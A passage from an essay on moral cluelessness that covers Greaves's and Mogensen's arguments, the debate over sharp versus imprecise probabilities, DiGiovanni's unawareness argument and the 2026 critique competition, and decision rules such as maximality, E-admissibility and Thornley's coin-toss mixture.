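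Giving each side a probability of 50% would not solve the problem. The principle of indifference works for the old woman because walking past her could cause anything that helping her could, in the same way. The argument that more people produce more inventions has no such counterpart among the arguments about damage to nature. The two sides rest on different evidence, and we have no reason to expect the gains and losses to be equally large. As Greaves says, no plausible principle requires equal probabilities for a claim and its denial whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

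If each of the million remote effects in the random walk has a 50.05% chance of being good, instead of an even chance, their expected sum is +1,000 units. If the chance is 49.95%, the expected sum is −1,000. Either sum is a hundred times the size of the foreseeable benefit, so the sign of the act's expected value depends on a tendency far too slight for anyone to measure.

Many everyday decisions also meet the three conditions, such as whether to have children, which job to accept or whether a government should raise taxes. Most people make these decisions without much distress. Greaves suggests that either donors worry too much about cluelessness or the three conditions miss the real source of their discomfort. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

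### Mogensen's argument about charities

*Maximality* is one rule for choosing when a set of probabilities does not settle which option is better. It permits an option unless some other option has higher expected value on every probability assignment in the set. In the running example, with a range of 20% to 70% for the chance of success, maximality permits both running the programme and dropping it. With a range of 40% to 70%, maximality does not permit dropping it.

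Mogensen applies this rule to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation hands out nets and, by a 2018 estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell, saves the life of a young child for about $4,500. The second looks far better, but Mogensen argues as follows:

1. A donor who wants to do the most good must count all the consequences of a gift, including remote ones.
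2. Remote consequences account for almost all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts. Nets may affect population, the environment and technology, and through these the risk of human extinction. One of Nick Bostrom's estimates implies that at least 10 quadrillion future lives depend on avoiding extinction. If so, an increase in that risk of 1 in 10 quadrillion would cancel out one life saved.
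3. The evidence about these effects is too incomplete and too mixed to justify a single probability assignment, so a reasonable donor has a set of them.
4. The set is wide enough to include at least one assignment on which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
5. By maximality, the donor may therefore give to either charity.

A donor who accepts the argument has no ranking of the two gifts. The argument gives no reason to prefer Make-A-Wish, and it doesn't imply that the gifts are equally good.

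The fourth step is the hardest to defend, and Mogensen admits that it rests largely on intuition. There is no satisfactory theory of how wide a person's set of probabilities should be. A wide range of possible chances doesn't by itself justify a wide set, as an example from the philosopher James Joyce shows. Someone draws a coin at random from an urn in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. The coin's chance of landing heads could be almost anything, but the right probability for heads is exactly 1/2. The fourth step is therefore defensible only if the reasons about nets lack the symmetry of the coins in the urn, and the evidence on fertility and population does seem to lack it.

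A gift to Make-A-Wish would no longer be permissible if a third charity had a higher expected value than Make-A-Wish on every assignment. Mogensen expects that the other leading global health charities would fail this condition, as nets do, and doubts that work on the far future would meet it, since there is so little evidence that such work achieves its aims.

Mogensen does not insist that maximality is correct, and is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right. The difficulty is finding a convincing decision theory that supports those rankings without understating the uncertainty. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* objects that even Mogensen's argument understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out some of the things we know least about.

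### One probability or many

The third step fails if a rational person must assign a single probability to every claim. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, defends that view with a pair of bets. Suppose the bets are about rain tomorrow, and a person knows in advance that both will be offered. Bet A pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. Bet B pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather.

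Now suppose the person's probabilities for rain run from 10% to 80%. The expected value of bet A then ranges from $12.50 to −$5, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality permits refusing bet A and then bet B, and so turning down the $5 that the two together guarantee. Someone with a single probability for rain would never refuse both, because bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%.

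Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that some models with sets of probabilities satisfy a slightly weaker requirement on such sequences. A person could also treat the two bets as one decision. Taking both is better than taking neither on every probability assignment in the set, so maximality rules out refusing both. The drawback, as Mogensen notes, is that a sequence of choices can then be irrational even if each choice in it is rational.

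Even if Elga is right, the bets don't show which probability to have. In the random-walk example, one donor might settle on 50.05% and another, with the same evidence, on 49.95%. They would reach opposite verdicts about the same act, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake.

Other defenders of single probabilities distinguish an estimate from how easily new evidence would change it. Someone might give a probability of 50% both to a fair coin landing heads and to a larger population raising the risk of extinction. No amount of research will change the first figure, but a month of reading might change the second to 30% or 70%. On this view, complex cluelessness means having a fragile estimate of something important, and the right response is to improve the estimate if there is time and otherwise to act on it.

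These defenders also argue that sets of probabilities make it too hard to learn from evidence. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and the set includes every possible starting estimate of that bias, however resistant to evidence. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, some estimates in the set will still favor tails, because they started with near certainty that the coin does. Excluding the most resistant estimates would help, but someone has to choose the cutoff, which is no less arbitrary than choosing a single number.

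Their other evidence comes from forecasting. People who put single numbers on messy political questions do better than chance, even when they know little about the details. This is a good reason to trust single numbers for events within a year or so, but a much weaker reason to trust them for an act's total consequences, since no one has ever scored a forecast of those.

One can also accept sets of probabilities but deny that they are wide enough to matter. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the far future should dominate many of our most important decisions, and that no plausible degree of imprecision undermines the case for reducing risks from AI. In terms of the running example, they think the whole range of probabilities for this work lies above the break-even point, whereas Mogensen suspects that it extends below. Without an agreed theory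 of how wide the range should be, the disagreement depends on judgement about particular interventions and the evidence for them.

### If the future itself might be bad

Most arguments for preventing extinction assume that the future will be good on balance. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) considers what follows if we don't know whether it will be. People now live longer and care about more kinds of beings, which is a reason for optimism. But such trends may not last for thousands of years, and the future could contain huge numbers of animals or digital minds that suffer. In the preprint's "strong" version of cluelessness, we are completely ignorant about whether the future will be good or bad. Good and bad futures then get equal probabilities, the expected value of the long-term future is zero, and preventing extinction matters mainly for the people alive today.

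The preprint tests this on a published estimate that a $250 billion health-system programme would cut the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes by 1% this century. Ignoring future generations reduces the life-years at stake from 10 quadrillion to 400 billion. On five of the comparison's six estimates, the programme then costs more per life-year than the best global health charities, which save a life-year for about $100. But if the probability that the future life-years are mostly good is 50.1% instead of 50%, the programme is cheaper than those charities on four of the six estimates. The smaller the future population, the higher this probability must be for the programme to be cheaper.

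The weak point is the step from ignorance to a 50% probability of a good future. As with population size, the reasons to expect a good future and the reasons to expect a bad one are not symmetrical. Someone who can't weigh them has a range of probabilities, perhaps from 40% to 60%, and across that range the expected value of the future runs from hugely negative to hugely positive. If it were zero, the lives of people today would always decide the choice, but they may not when we don't know whether it is positive or negative.

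Greaves and MacAskill argue that some work on AI avoids this problem. In some scenarios, a long-lasting civilisation will exist whether or not people keep control of AI. Safety work then affects what that civilisation is like, and improving it is worthwhile even if it would otherwise be worse than no civilisation at all. *Axiological Cluelessness* largely accepts this but suggests that such lasting improvements are probably harder to achieve than near-term ones. The work must also make that civilisation better rather than worse, so the question about sign remains.

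### Which arguments apply to a single risk

Lenman's argument applies only to total consequences. Remote effects may make a malaria net harmful overall, but the net still keeps mosquitoes off a child. Likewise, most of a treaty's remote effects will come too late to change the chance of nuclear war before 2045. Whether a measure reduces a given risk also doesn't depend on whether the future will be good. A laboratory safety rule could make a pandemic less likely even if human extinction would be better overall.

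Complex cluelessness, by contrast, can arise about a single risk, as with cuts in nuclear arsenals. Extinction is also a single risk, and Mogensen's argument depends on our not knowing whether bed nets raise or lower it. Researchers can use trials, near misses and scored forecasts to make progress on a risk with a date and a fairly short causal chain, but these methods don't help with effects that take thousands of years.

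The dispute over single and multiple probabilities affects both questions about one risk and questions about total consequences. A government agency whose only duty is to reduce one risk would still have to take a side in it. A donor who wants to do the most good also has to consider total consequences.

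## The argument from possibilities nobody has thought of

The arguments about malaria nets concern consequences that people know to look for, such as a larger population or a less responsive government. An act may also have consequences that nobody has thought of, and some of them could matter more than the known ones. Philosophers call this situation *unawareness*, a term that also covers possibilities people understand only in outline.

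Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* illustrates the argument with an Australian conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and must choose between releasing a moth that may eat it and continuing to pull up the plants by hand. The conservationist considers that the moth might or might not eat the cactus, but not that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Better probabilities for the first two possibilities would not make up for leaving out the third. In the 1920s the moth did destroy Australia's prickly pear, but some other imported species had worse results.

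The consequences nobody has thought of can also be good. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, coal was the obvious alternative. Choosing hydropower was arguably right, but the decision-makers didn't know one of the best reasons for it, which was that avoiding coal would help the climate.

In 2025 DiGiovanni published a series of essays arguing that, because of unawareness, we cannot justify ranking any action above any other by its total consequences. A shorter restatement and a competition for critics followed in June 2026.

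### The three premises

The argument is addressed to *impartial altruists*, people who want to do good and who give equal weight to everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni divides it into three premises:

- The normative premise: to justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, you must expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give the first action a higher expected value.
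- The conceptual premise: if your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no argument for expecting the idealised self to rank the first action higher, lower or equal.
- The empirical premise: our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

If all three are true, nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. Mogensen reached a similar conclusion about two charities, but this one applies to every pair of actions. People would still have other reasons for acting, such as honesty, compassion and loyalty to friends, which do not depend on adding up consequences over the whole future. DiGiovanni expects people to keep following them.

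Several critics read the premises as more demanding than DiGiovanni intended, so DiGiovanni clarified them in September 2026. You don't have to know what your idealised self would conclude. If you had exactly as much reason to expect a value of +x as of −x, for every x, you should expect zero. DiGiovanni accepts that there are impartial reasons to give to a good charity, but denies that they outweigh the reasons against it. A preference is arbitrary if you have no more justification for it than for the opposite preference, not merely because nobody can justify it formally.

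### Replacing one expected value with a set

An ordinary calculation of expected value needs a list of outcomes and a value for each. Nobody can list everything an act might lead to over billions of years, so people think in broad hypotheses, such as "AI takes over", each of which covers a vast number of possible histories. DiGiovanni values a strategy in four steps:

1. List the broad hypotheses you have thought of, and add a *catch-all* that stands for every possibility they leave out.
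2. Divide each hypothesis into finer versions.
3. Give each finer version a value, and collect all the probability assignments over these versions that your evidence leaves open.
4. Calculate the strategy's expected value on each assignment.

The result is a set of expected values. As with maximality, one strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment. If each strategy has the higher value on some assignment, DiGiovanni considers them incomparable and suspends judgement.

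Suppose "AI takes over" covers two cases, one in which the AI builds a flourishing civilisation, worth 1, and one in which it builds nothing of value, worth 0. If the evidence allows any probability from 10% to 60% for the flourishing case given a takeover, the value of the broad hypothesis could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. Dividing the cases further might narrow the range. But the number of categories multiplies with every feature added, and "a flourishing civilisation" itself covers futures that differ enormously in value.

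Greaves and MacAskill think this problem is not new, since we also lack information under ordinary uncertainty and still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes. Someone betting on a die of unknown bias knows what each of the six results would be worth, but nobody can say what the possibilities in the catch-all would be worth.

How much the catch-all matters depends on its size. In the running example, the known considerations gave the programme an expected gain of 0.8 points. If the unknown ones could add or subtract the equivalent of half a point, the total would lie between +0.3 and +1.3, and the programme would still be worth running. If they could add or subtract 2 points, the range would be −1.2 to +2.8, and it would be unclear whether the programme did more good than harm. Every decision involves some unknown considerations,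 so the argument needs a reason to think that their effect is large compared with that of the known ones.

### Biased sampling

One such reason is what DiGiovanni calls *biased sampling*. The considerations people have found may not be typical of the ones that exist, because people notice possibilities that interest them, read what their friends read, and inherit the concerns of whoever started their field.

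Suppose a team has found ten equally important considerations about a policy, seven in favour and three against. If both kinds are equally easy to find, about 70% of all considerations, found and unfound, should be in favour. If favourable ones are three times as easy to find, dividing the seven by three corrects for this and gives a ratio of 7/3 to 3, so only about 44% are in favour. If unfavourable ones are three times as easy to find, the ratio is 7 to 1, and about 88% are in favour. The sample supports the policy unless favourable considerations are more than 7/3 times as easy to find, and the team has no record from which to estimate how much easier they are.

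New discoveries raise the same problem. DiGiovanni imagines someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds and then learns that the campaign could help a hostile AI win human sympathy. This is a reason for pessimism about the campaign, but it doesn't settle how pessimistic the campaigner should become about everything still undiscovered. Working that out by the rules of probability requires knowing how likely people were to think of this harm if the catch-all contains many others like it, and how likely if it contains few, and nobody knows either probability.

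DiGiovanni also appeals to history. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a medieval altruist who, wanting to benefit the distant future, might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without ever considering the value of science. In a more recent case, persuading people to eat less beef seems to help animals, but if they eat chicken instead, many more animals suffer, because each chicken provides so little meat. If past altruists repeatedly discovered that they were wrong about whether their actions did good or harm, present ones will probably make more such discoveries.

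The recent cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), an online question session, Ben West objected that people already knew about these risks but had misjudged their size. West recalled reading about the beef problem in a 2007 post. He also thought that the main ideas in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways to do good, had mostly become more precise since 2016, without any great surprises. DiGiovanni replied that people had known of the risks only in outline and so gave them too little weight. This reply fits the definition of unawareness, but it makes the historical argument hard to test, because almost any underestimated risk could count as one known only in outline.

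### A case with four long-run outcomes

DiGiovanni's calculations about an effort to make an AI takeover less likely, mentioned earlier, work as follows. The future settles permanently into one of four outcomes: a rogue AI colonises space, benevolent humans do, malevolent humans do, or something else happens, such as nobody from Earth colonising space at all. The effort's total effect is the change in each outcome's probability multiplied by its value, added up over the four:

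| Outcome | Change in probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Something else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 |

The effort looks good if the future run by benevolent humans is worth 2.0. If that future is worth 0.2, its contribution falls to +0.0020 and the total becomes −0.0122, even though the effort is just as successful at preventing a takeover.

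The second calculation makes the strange assumption that well-meaning humans would produce less than a third of the value a rogue AI would. But even without that assumption, the total is negative whenever the benevolent future is worth less than 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue AI's future. At a value of 1, for instance, the total is −0.0042, even though benevolent humans would then do better than the AI. This happens because only half of the probability taken from the rogue AI goes to benevolent humans. Most of the rest goes to "something else", which has a value of zero here. If all of it went to benevolent humans, the total would be positive whenever their future was worth more than 0.7.

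In another two of DiGiovanni's calculations, the effort cuts the chance of a takeover by 0.2 percentage points, and the only difference is which outcomes become more likely instead. When all of the 0.2 points go to benevolent humans, the total is +0.0010. When four fifths go to "something else", which has a value of −0.2, the total is −0.0003.

Even someone who is sure how the outcomes rank may not know whether an effort to change their probabilities does more good than harm. Suppose an effort moves 10 percentage points of probability from the rogue AI to benevolent humans and 1 point from the rogue AI to malevolent humans. If the benevolent future is better than the AI's by 1 unit and the malevolent one is worse by 5, the effort raises expected value by 0.10 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. If the malevolent future is worse by 20, the effort lowers expected value by 0.10, even though it is ten times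 as likely to help benevolent humans as malevolent ones.

For example, DiGiovanni's "wild guesses" run from 0.2 to 2 for the value of the benevolent future and from 0 to 1 for the rogue AI's. The calculations don't show that the evidence is compatible with both ends of each range, and someone with a good argument that the benevolent future is worth at least 1.5 could accept every other number in the table and support the effort. Treating the numbers separately may also exaggerate the uncertainty, because whatever makes a future with benevolent humans disappointing, such as the difficulty of creating a good civilisation, might also lower the value of the AI's future.

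Asked in the question session what should go into the set, DiGiovanni recommended setting probabilities as an orthodox thinker would and, where the choice among several assignments seemed arbitrary, including all of them. This is hard to apply consistently, because people differ in what they find arbitrary.

### Whether unknown effects cancel out

A common reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation and only known effects should influence a decision. DiGiovanni quotes MacAskill making this argument about the effects of changing who is born. Greaves accepts it for simple cluelessness.

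DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad on balance is different from having reason to think they cancel exactly. Even if they did cancel yesterday, discovering a new harm today would give us evidence about the effects still undiscovered, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that evidence left the balance unchanged. Robi Rahman, a commenter, saw this as good news because we can correct our estimates if discoveries reveal which way they are biased. But DiGiovanni's point was that discoveries suggest several corrections at once. The new harm might be the first of many, or it might be the worst one, found first because it was the easiest to see.

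Michael Dickens, who entered the competition, defended cancellation with a thought experiment. Alice has two hidden piles of heavy objects and asks which is heavier. She is right-handed, which might favour the right pile, but she reads from left to right, which might favour the left. Dickens would be surprised if the piles weighed exactly the same, but he would expect the difference between them to be zero on average. If Alice then took a pebble from the left pile, he would think that pile slightly more likely to be the heavier one, since she was more likely to pick an object from the bigger pile.

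Jim Buhler, another entrant, objected that the pebble is much better evidence than anything known before, so it doesn't test whether the earlier reasons cancelled out. A fairer test would use trivial evidence, such as a breeze that blows some dust from one pile to the other. If the earlier reasons balanced exactly, the dust should decide the bet. DiGiovanni has a similar example about a pause in AI development. Someone has no idea whether a pause would make a catastrophe more or less likely, then learns that an open letter supporting one has gained 6,000 signatures on top of its 34,000. DiGiovanni thinks this person should still have no idea, while Dickens thinks they have learned something and may now lean one way.

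Both may be right about their own example. In the example of the piles, all that is at stake is which one is heavier, and the known reasons are so weak that treating them as equal does no harm. The arguments about a pause are detailed and serious, and they concern different things, so anyone who treats them as exactly equal is making a substantial claim.

Another exchange in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's session suggests a compromise. A participant, RobertJones, posted questions on behalf of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about Joyce's urn, in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. DiGiovanni accepted that the right probability for the coin is exactly 1/2, but said that general arguments, such as the one about biased sampling, give us reason to think the catch-all lacks the urn's symmetry. The follow-up question was whether the catch-all's possible effect is limited by how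 much those biases could plausibly matter. If so, a large enough known benefit could settle the sign. In the example with ten considerations, a team that could rule out a bias greater than two to one would know that most considerations favoured the policy.

### Whether known considerations are a guide to unknown ones

DiGiovanni disputes the view that the unknown effects, even if they don't cancel, probably resemble the known ones. On this view, if most of what we have found supports a policy, most of what we haven't found probably does too. That inference works for an opinion poll that samples at random, but DiGiovanni argues that people don't discover considerations at random, and that not knowing the direction of the bias is no reason to assume there isn't any.

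A related suggestion is to copy strategies that worked when people knew less. Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, imagined an altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons but might have guessed that peace, wisdom and better institutions were worth promoting. That guess looks good today, so the same causes may be a good choice now. DiGiovanni accepts this as evidence, but only weak evidence. The altruist's causes benefited humans over two centuries, through social forces that people already partly understood. The benefits shrink or disappear once one counts farmed animals, whose numbers grew enormously as humanity prospered. Effects on a civilisation spread across space might also depend on causes that had no influence on the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

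Others prefer to trust simple arguments, because every added step is another chance to be wrong. If each step has an 80% chance of being right, a one-step effect has an 80% chance of being real, and a five-step effect only 33%. But there may be one simple effect and a thousand complicated ones, so the complicated ones could still matter more in total. They can be ignored only if they roughly cancel out or add up to little, and whether they do is the subject of the earlier dispute.

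### Whether the argument rules out ordinary decisions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that we also lack precise models in everyday life and overlook things all the time, yet we are presumably not clueless there. If unawareness makes it impossible to compare charities, it would seem to make it impossible to compare lunches too.

DiGiovanni answers that actions become incomparable only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. No reasonable way of filling in the details makes eating a sandwich likely to be fatal. We understand how food affects the body, and sandwiches have an excellent safety record. We have no comparable understanding or record for the total consequences of an action. The clarifications of September 2026 stress that this is a difference of degree.

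Dickens was not persuaded, arguing that because unawareness concerns what lies outside a person's model, no one can know that less lies outside the model of a sandwich than outside the model of the far future. Every sandwich is also new, so trusting the record of past ones takes the same kind of leap as trusting a best guess about the future.

The record of sandwiches is more useful than Dickens allows, though. Billions of people eat lunch and survive, which limits how dangerous it can be, even through causes nobody has thought of, because those would show up as deaths too. Similarly, the heart trial showed that two drugs were deadly before anyone could explain why. Observing the outcome makes up for gaps in the model. But nobody has ever observed the total consequences of an act, so no comparable record limits how much the model of the far future leaves out.

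Many decisions about grave risks fall between everyday choices and attempts to shape the far future. Flu vaccines had a long record by 1976, which limited the possible harm without ruling it out. There is much less evidence about what an untried programme against an unprecedented catastrophe might do. Even a short horizon may not make the problem easier. DiGiovanni argues that if advanced AI compresses a century of change into a few years, those years may be as hard to foresee as a century normally is.

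West asked whether we would still be clueless about building a movement for AI safety if we understood movements that try to shape new technologies as well as economists understood economies in the twentieth century. DiGiovanni suspected that we would, because a theory of such movements would have to capture an enormously complicated set of causes, and even if it was accurate over a few years, it might not be accurate about the far future. But DiGiovanni allowed that enough evidence and theory could in principle end our cluelessness, and guessed that rapid progress in AI was already putting us in a slightly better position to reason about the future.

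### Whether a best guess is good enough

If the possible benefits and harms are of equal size, a hunch about which action is better is worth following even if it is only slightly more reliable than chance. Lewis, one of the critics DiGiovanni quotes, argues that the record of political forecasting is evidence that such hunches are at least that reliable, because judging which actions tend to be better requires similar thinking.

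DiGiovanni accepts that this is weak evidence in favour of our hunches, but sees reasons to doubt them. Hunches may track something other than the truth, such as which possibilities are vivid or fashionable, and they have to be weighed against explicit models whose results are unclear. If the evidence allowed an accuracy of anywhere between 45% and 60%, nobody could say whether following a hunch was better than doing the opposite. Random errors alone would pull accuracy down towards 50% but not below it. Accuracy below 50% would require a systematic bias, so the dispute depends on whether such a bias is plausible enough to take seriously.

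Dickens places predictions on a spectrum that runs from dice through geopolitics to the far future, and sees no reason to draw a line between geopolitics and the far future. People also have sound reasons that they can't state. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it, and nobody can fully explain how. DiGiovanni agreed in September that intuition is sometimes justified, and objected only to relying on it to judge total consequences.

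Mathematicians' intuitions improve because they learn from proofs which of their hunches were right, and forecasters' intuitions improve because they learn from events. Altruists never get such feedback on their hunches about total consequences, which suggests why judging the far future is different. Their hunches could still be better than chance, since skills learned elsewhere may carry over.

### Deferring to a better-informed self

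Some philosophers argue that incomparability itself leads to contradictions. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) gives an influential example, roughly as follows. You can't decide whether a career as a teacher or as a musician would be better for you, and adding $100 to either one wouldn't settle it. Two envelopes, left and right, each contain an offer of one of these careers. A coin toss decided which offer went in which envelope, and you don't know the result. Someone then adds $100 to the left envelope.

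The left envelope seems the obvious choice, since both give you an even chance of each career and only the left adds $100. But you know that if you looked inside, you would see one career with $100 and a different career without it. You can't rank these, so you would have no preference. Deferring to your better-informed self would therefore mean having no preference now. Hare cautiously favours taking the money. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* defends this choice against a standard objection, that it can require you to choose an option that could not turn out better than the alternative, but then argues that the rule behind it has worse problems.

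Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, rely on two principles:

- One lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's.
- If one lottery gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones, it is better.

These principles can conflict when two people both find the two careers incomparable. Under the first plan, a coin toss decides which of them becomes a teacher and which a musician, and both get a small pay rise. Under the second plan, the coin toss makes both of them teachers or both musicians, with no rise. Each person has the same chance of each career under both plans but gets a rise only under the first, so the first plan is better by the second principle. But whichever outcomes of the two plans we compare, one person has the same career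 with more pay under the first plan, while the other has a different career that can't be ranked against the one they have under the second. No outcome of the first plan is better overall, so by the first principle the plan isn't better. Tarsney and colleagues conclude, given some modest further assumptions, that such incomparability does not exist.

DiGiovanni replies that these principles don't show which of two real actions has the better expected consequences, so they can't justify preferring either. That seems right as far as it goes. A proof that either one of two charities is better or they are equally good would not help a donor who can't tell which of these is true.

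The reply works less well for the normative premise, which already refers to an idealised self. A competition entry, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, points out that the premise is therefore a claim about what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, and that one may reach such a conclusion indirectly. DiGiovanni said in September that the argument doesn't strictly depend on deferring to the idealised self. Without that deference, the argument needs some other account of what justifies an impartial preference. DiGiovanni admits to being relatively confused about this premise and considers it a promising target for criticism.

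### Where justified preference stops

In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) tries to find the point at which our understanding becomes too coarse. The essay is a story about a train that travels from easy choices towards a country where people's preferences are no better justified than the opposite ones. Passengers should get off before the border, but nobody knows where it is.

At the first stop, the choice is whether to press a button that is certain to cause human extinction. Anyone who is sure that extinction is bad can confidently refuse. At the second, the choice is whether to prevent a superintelligent AI from trying to wipe out humanity. The AI might fail, and people might learn something from the attempt that protected them later, so preventing it could conceivably raise the risk of extinction. Buhler compares this to forest management, where putting out every small fire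 can make later fires worse. The worry is negligible here but grows at each later stop, as the threat shifts to a group of expert bioengineers, then the leaders of all the nuclear states, then a single president, each less likely to succeed than the last.

Applying the argument to real policies, such as persuading the US government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, raises other worries. The spending might draw attention away from AI, or rivals might see it as part of a hostile strategy. One person who follows the argument part of the way always stops well before this point, but admits that the exact stopping point is a bit arbitrary.

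Buhler uses the story to separate two claims. *Unconditional cluelessness* means that nobody could justify an impartial preference in any situation, even an imaginary one. The extinction button refutes this, and DiGiovanni concedes that with much more evidence we might be able to compare some actions. *Expansive cluelessness* means that people today can't justify such a preference in nearly any situation they face. The story doesn't refute this, but it shows that anyone who holds this view has to explain why we can justify a preference in the imaginary case but in almost no real one.

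A commenter objected that the button is an easy case only because its description includes its consequences. A real button labelled "guaranteed extinction" might do something else. Buhler replied with the case of the AI, where the result is uncertain but the choice still seems clear. That case also includes information that real decisions lack, since everyone on the train knows what the AI wants and that the intervention will stop it. Much of the work described in earlier sections, from tracing causal paths to scoring forecasts, is meant to supply this kind of information, at least about a single risk.

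### The 2026 competition

PhilEvents' *CFP* (2026), the call for entries, offered ordinary prizes of up to $2,500 and a separate prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the contest received 76 essays. The three judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who had collaborated with DiGiovanni on related work.

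Elliott Thornley won first place for arguing that options involving chance can rule some actions out even when probabilities are imprecise. Magnus Vinding and an author writing as Impartial Partially shared second place. Vinding proposed degrees of justification in place of a yes-or-no verdict, and Impartial Partially defended a form of *bracketing*, which means setting aside the effects one can't judge. The judges saw promise in these approaches, but the essays had not significantly changed their minds, so they did not award the large prize, which remains open.

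That outcome is only modest evidence that the argument is sound. Two of the three judges had a stake in it, and people rarely abandon a position they have worked on for years because of one essay. The organisers acknowledged that the panel was not ideal and said they had tried to recruit other experts. Mogensen had no part in the 2025 essays but had defended a similar conclusion about charities. The competition does show that the critics had not agreed on a single mistake, since the winners and the shortlisted authors attacked different premises.

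DiGiovanni argues that the practical consequences depend on which premise is wrong. If it is permissible to set aside the effects one can't judge, altruists should probably concentrate on near-term problems. If they should instead form a best guess about everything, that guess has to include as many speculative considerations as possible, however strange. And if the argument doesn't apply to cautious steps such as saving money until more is known, altruists should prefer those steps to many of the projects they now support.

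## Choosing when probabilities are known only within a range

Several critics of the unawareness argument accepted that our evidence may leave a whole set of probabilities open, but disputed what someone with such a set is justified in doing. The same dispute arises over a single risk. In the running example, a chance of success between 20% and 70% gave the programme an expected gain between −0.4 and +1.1 points, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The main rules for such cases disagree:

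| Rule | What it looks for | Verdict on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | An option that no other beats on every probability | Run it or do nothing |
| E-admissibility | An option that is best on at least one probability | Run it or do nothing |
| Maximin over the set | The highest worst-case expected value | Do nothing (0 against −0.4) |
| Minimax regret | The smallest worst-case regret | Run it (0.4 against 1.1) |
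| Midpoint | The highest middle value | Run it (0.35 against 0) |

### Options that are best on some probability

*E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi formulated, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one probability assignment in the set. The programme is best if its chance of working is above 1/3, and doing nothing is best if it is lower, so both are permitted. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, notes that E-admissibility and maximality always permit the same options when there are only two to choose from. Both rules permit fewer options as evidence narrows the set.

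Their main fault is that they often leave the choice open, as when they allow a funder either to run the programme or not to run it. Greaves considers a stricter rule, which permits an option only if no alternative beats it on any probability assignment. That rule would forbid both choices. Levi added further tests for choosing among the E-admissible options, such as comparing how secure they are. If security is judged by the worst case, the funder should not run the programme.

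With three options, maximality and E-admissibility can give different results. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a choice between a bet that pays 1 if an event happens, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, and a certain payment of 0.4, where the probability of the event is between 25% and 75%. No option has a higher expected value than another at every probability in that range, so maximality permits all three. But at every probability, one of the bets has an expected value of at least 0.5, so the certain payment is never best and E-admissibility rules it out.

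### Thornley's coin toss

Thornley's winning essay in the cluelessness competition of August 2026 uses a case like this against DiGiovanni's conclusion that no impartial preference is justified. Suppose you know so little about some claim X that your set includes a probability below 1% and another above 99%. You can do one of three things:

- save 100 lives if X is true
- save 100 lives if X is false
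- save 1 life for certain

The first bet saves less than one life in expectation if the probability of X is below 1%, and the second does if it is above 99%. Neither bet beats saving one life for certain at every possible probability of X, so by DiGiovanni's standard you can't justify preferring either bet to the certain option. Thornley finds this implausible, because whenever one bet saves less than one life in expectation, the other saves more than 99.

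Now suppose you also have a fair coin. You could take the first bet if it lands heads and the second if it lands tails. If the probability of X is p, the expected number of lives saved is

0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50

The result is 50 for every value of p, so this *mixed action* (a plan that lets a random device pick among several actions) beats saving one life on every assignment in the set. Thornley then relies on two principles that DiGiovanni seems to accept. If one action beats another on every assignment, you can expect your idealised self to rank it higher, and if you can expect that, you are justified in preferring it. You are therefore justified in preferring the coin toss to the certain option, even if all three of DiGiovanni's premises are true.

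The result is general. If an option is not best on any assignment, then on each assignment some other option does better. The minimax theorem of game theory, applied to a game in which an opponent picks the assignment most favorable to the original option, then implies that a single mixture of the other options does better on every assignment. Schervish and colleagues prove a version of this and show that it needs technical conditions. For example, it holds if the set of probabilities includes its boundary but can fail if part of the boundary is missing.

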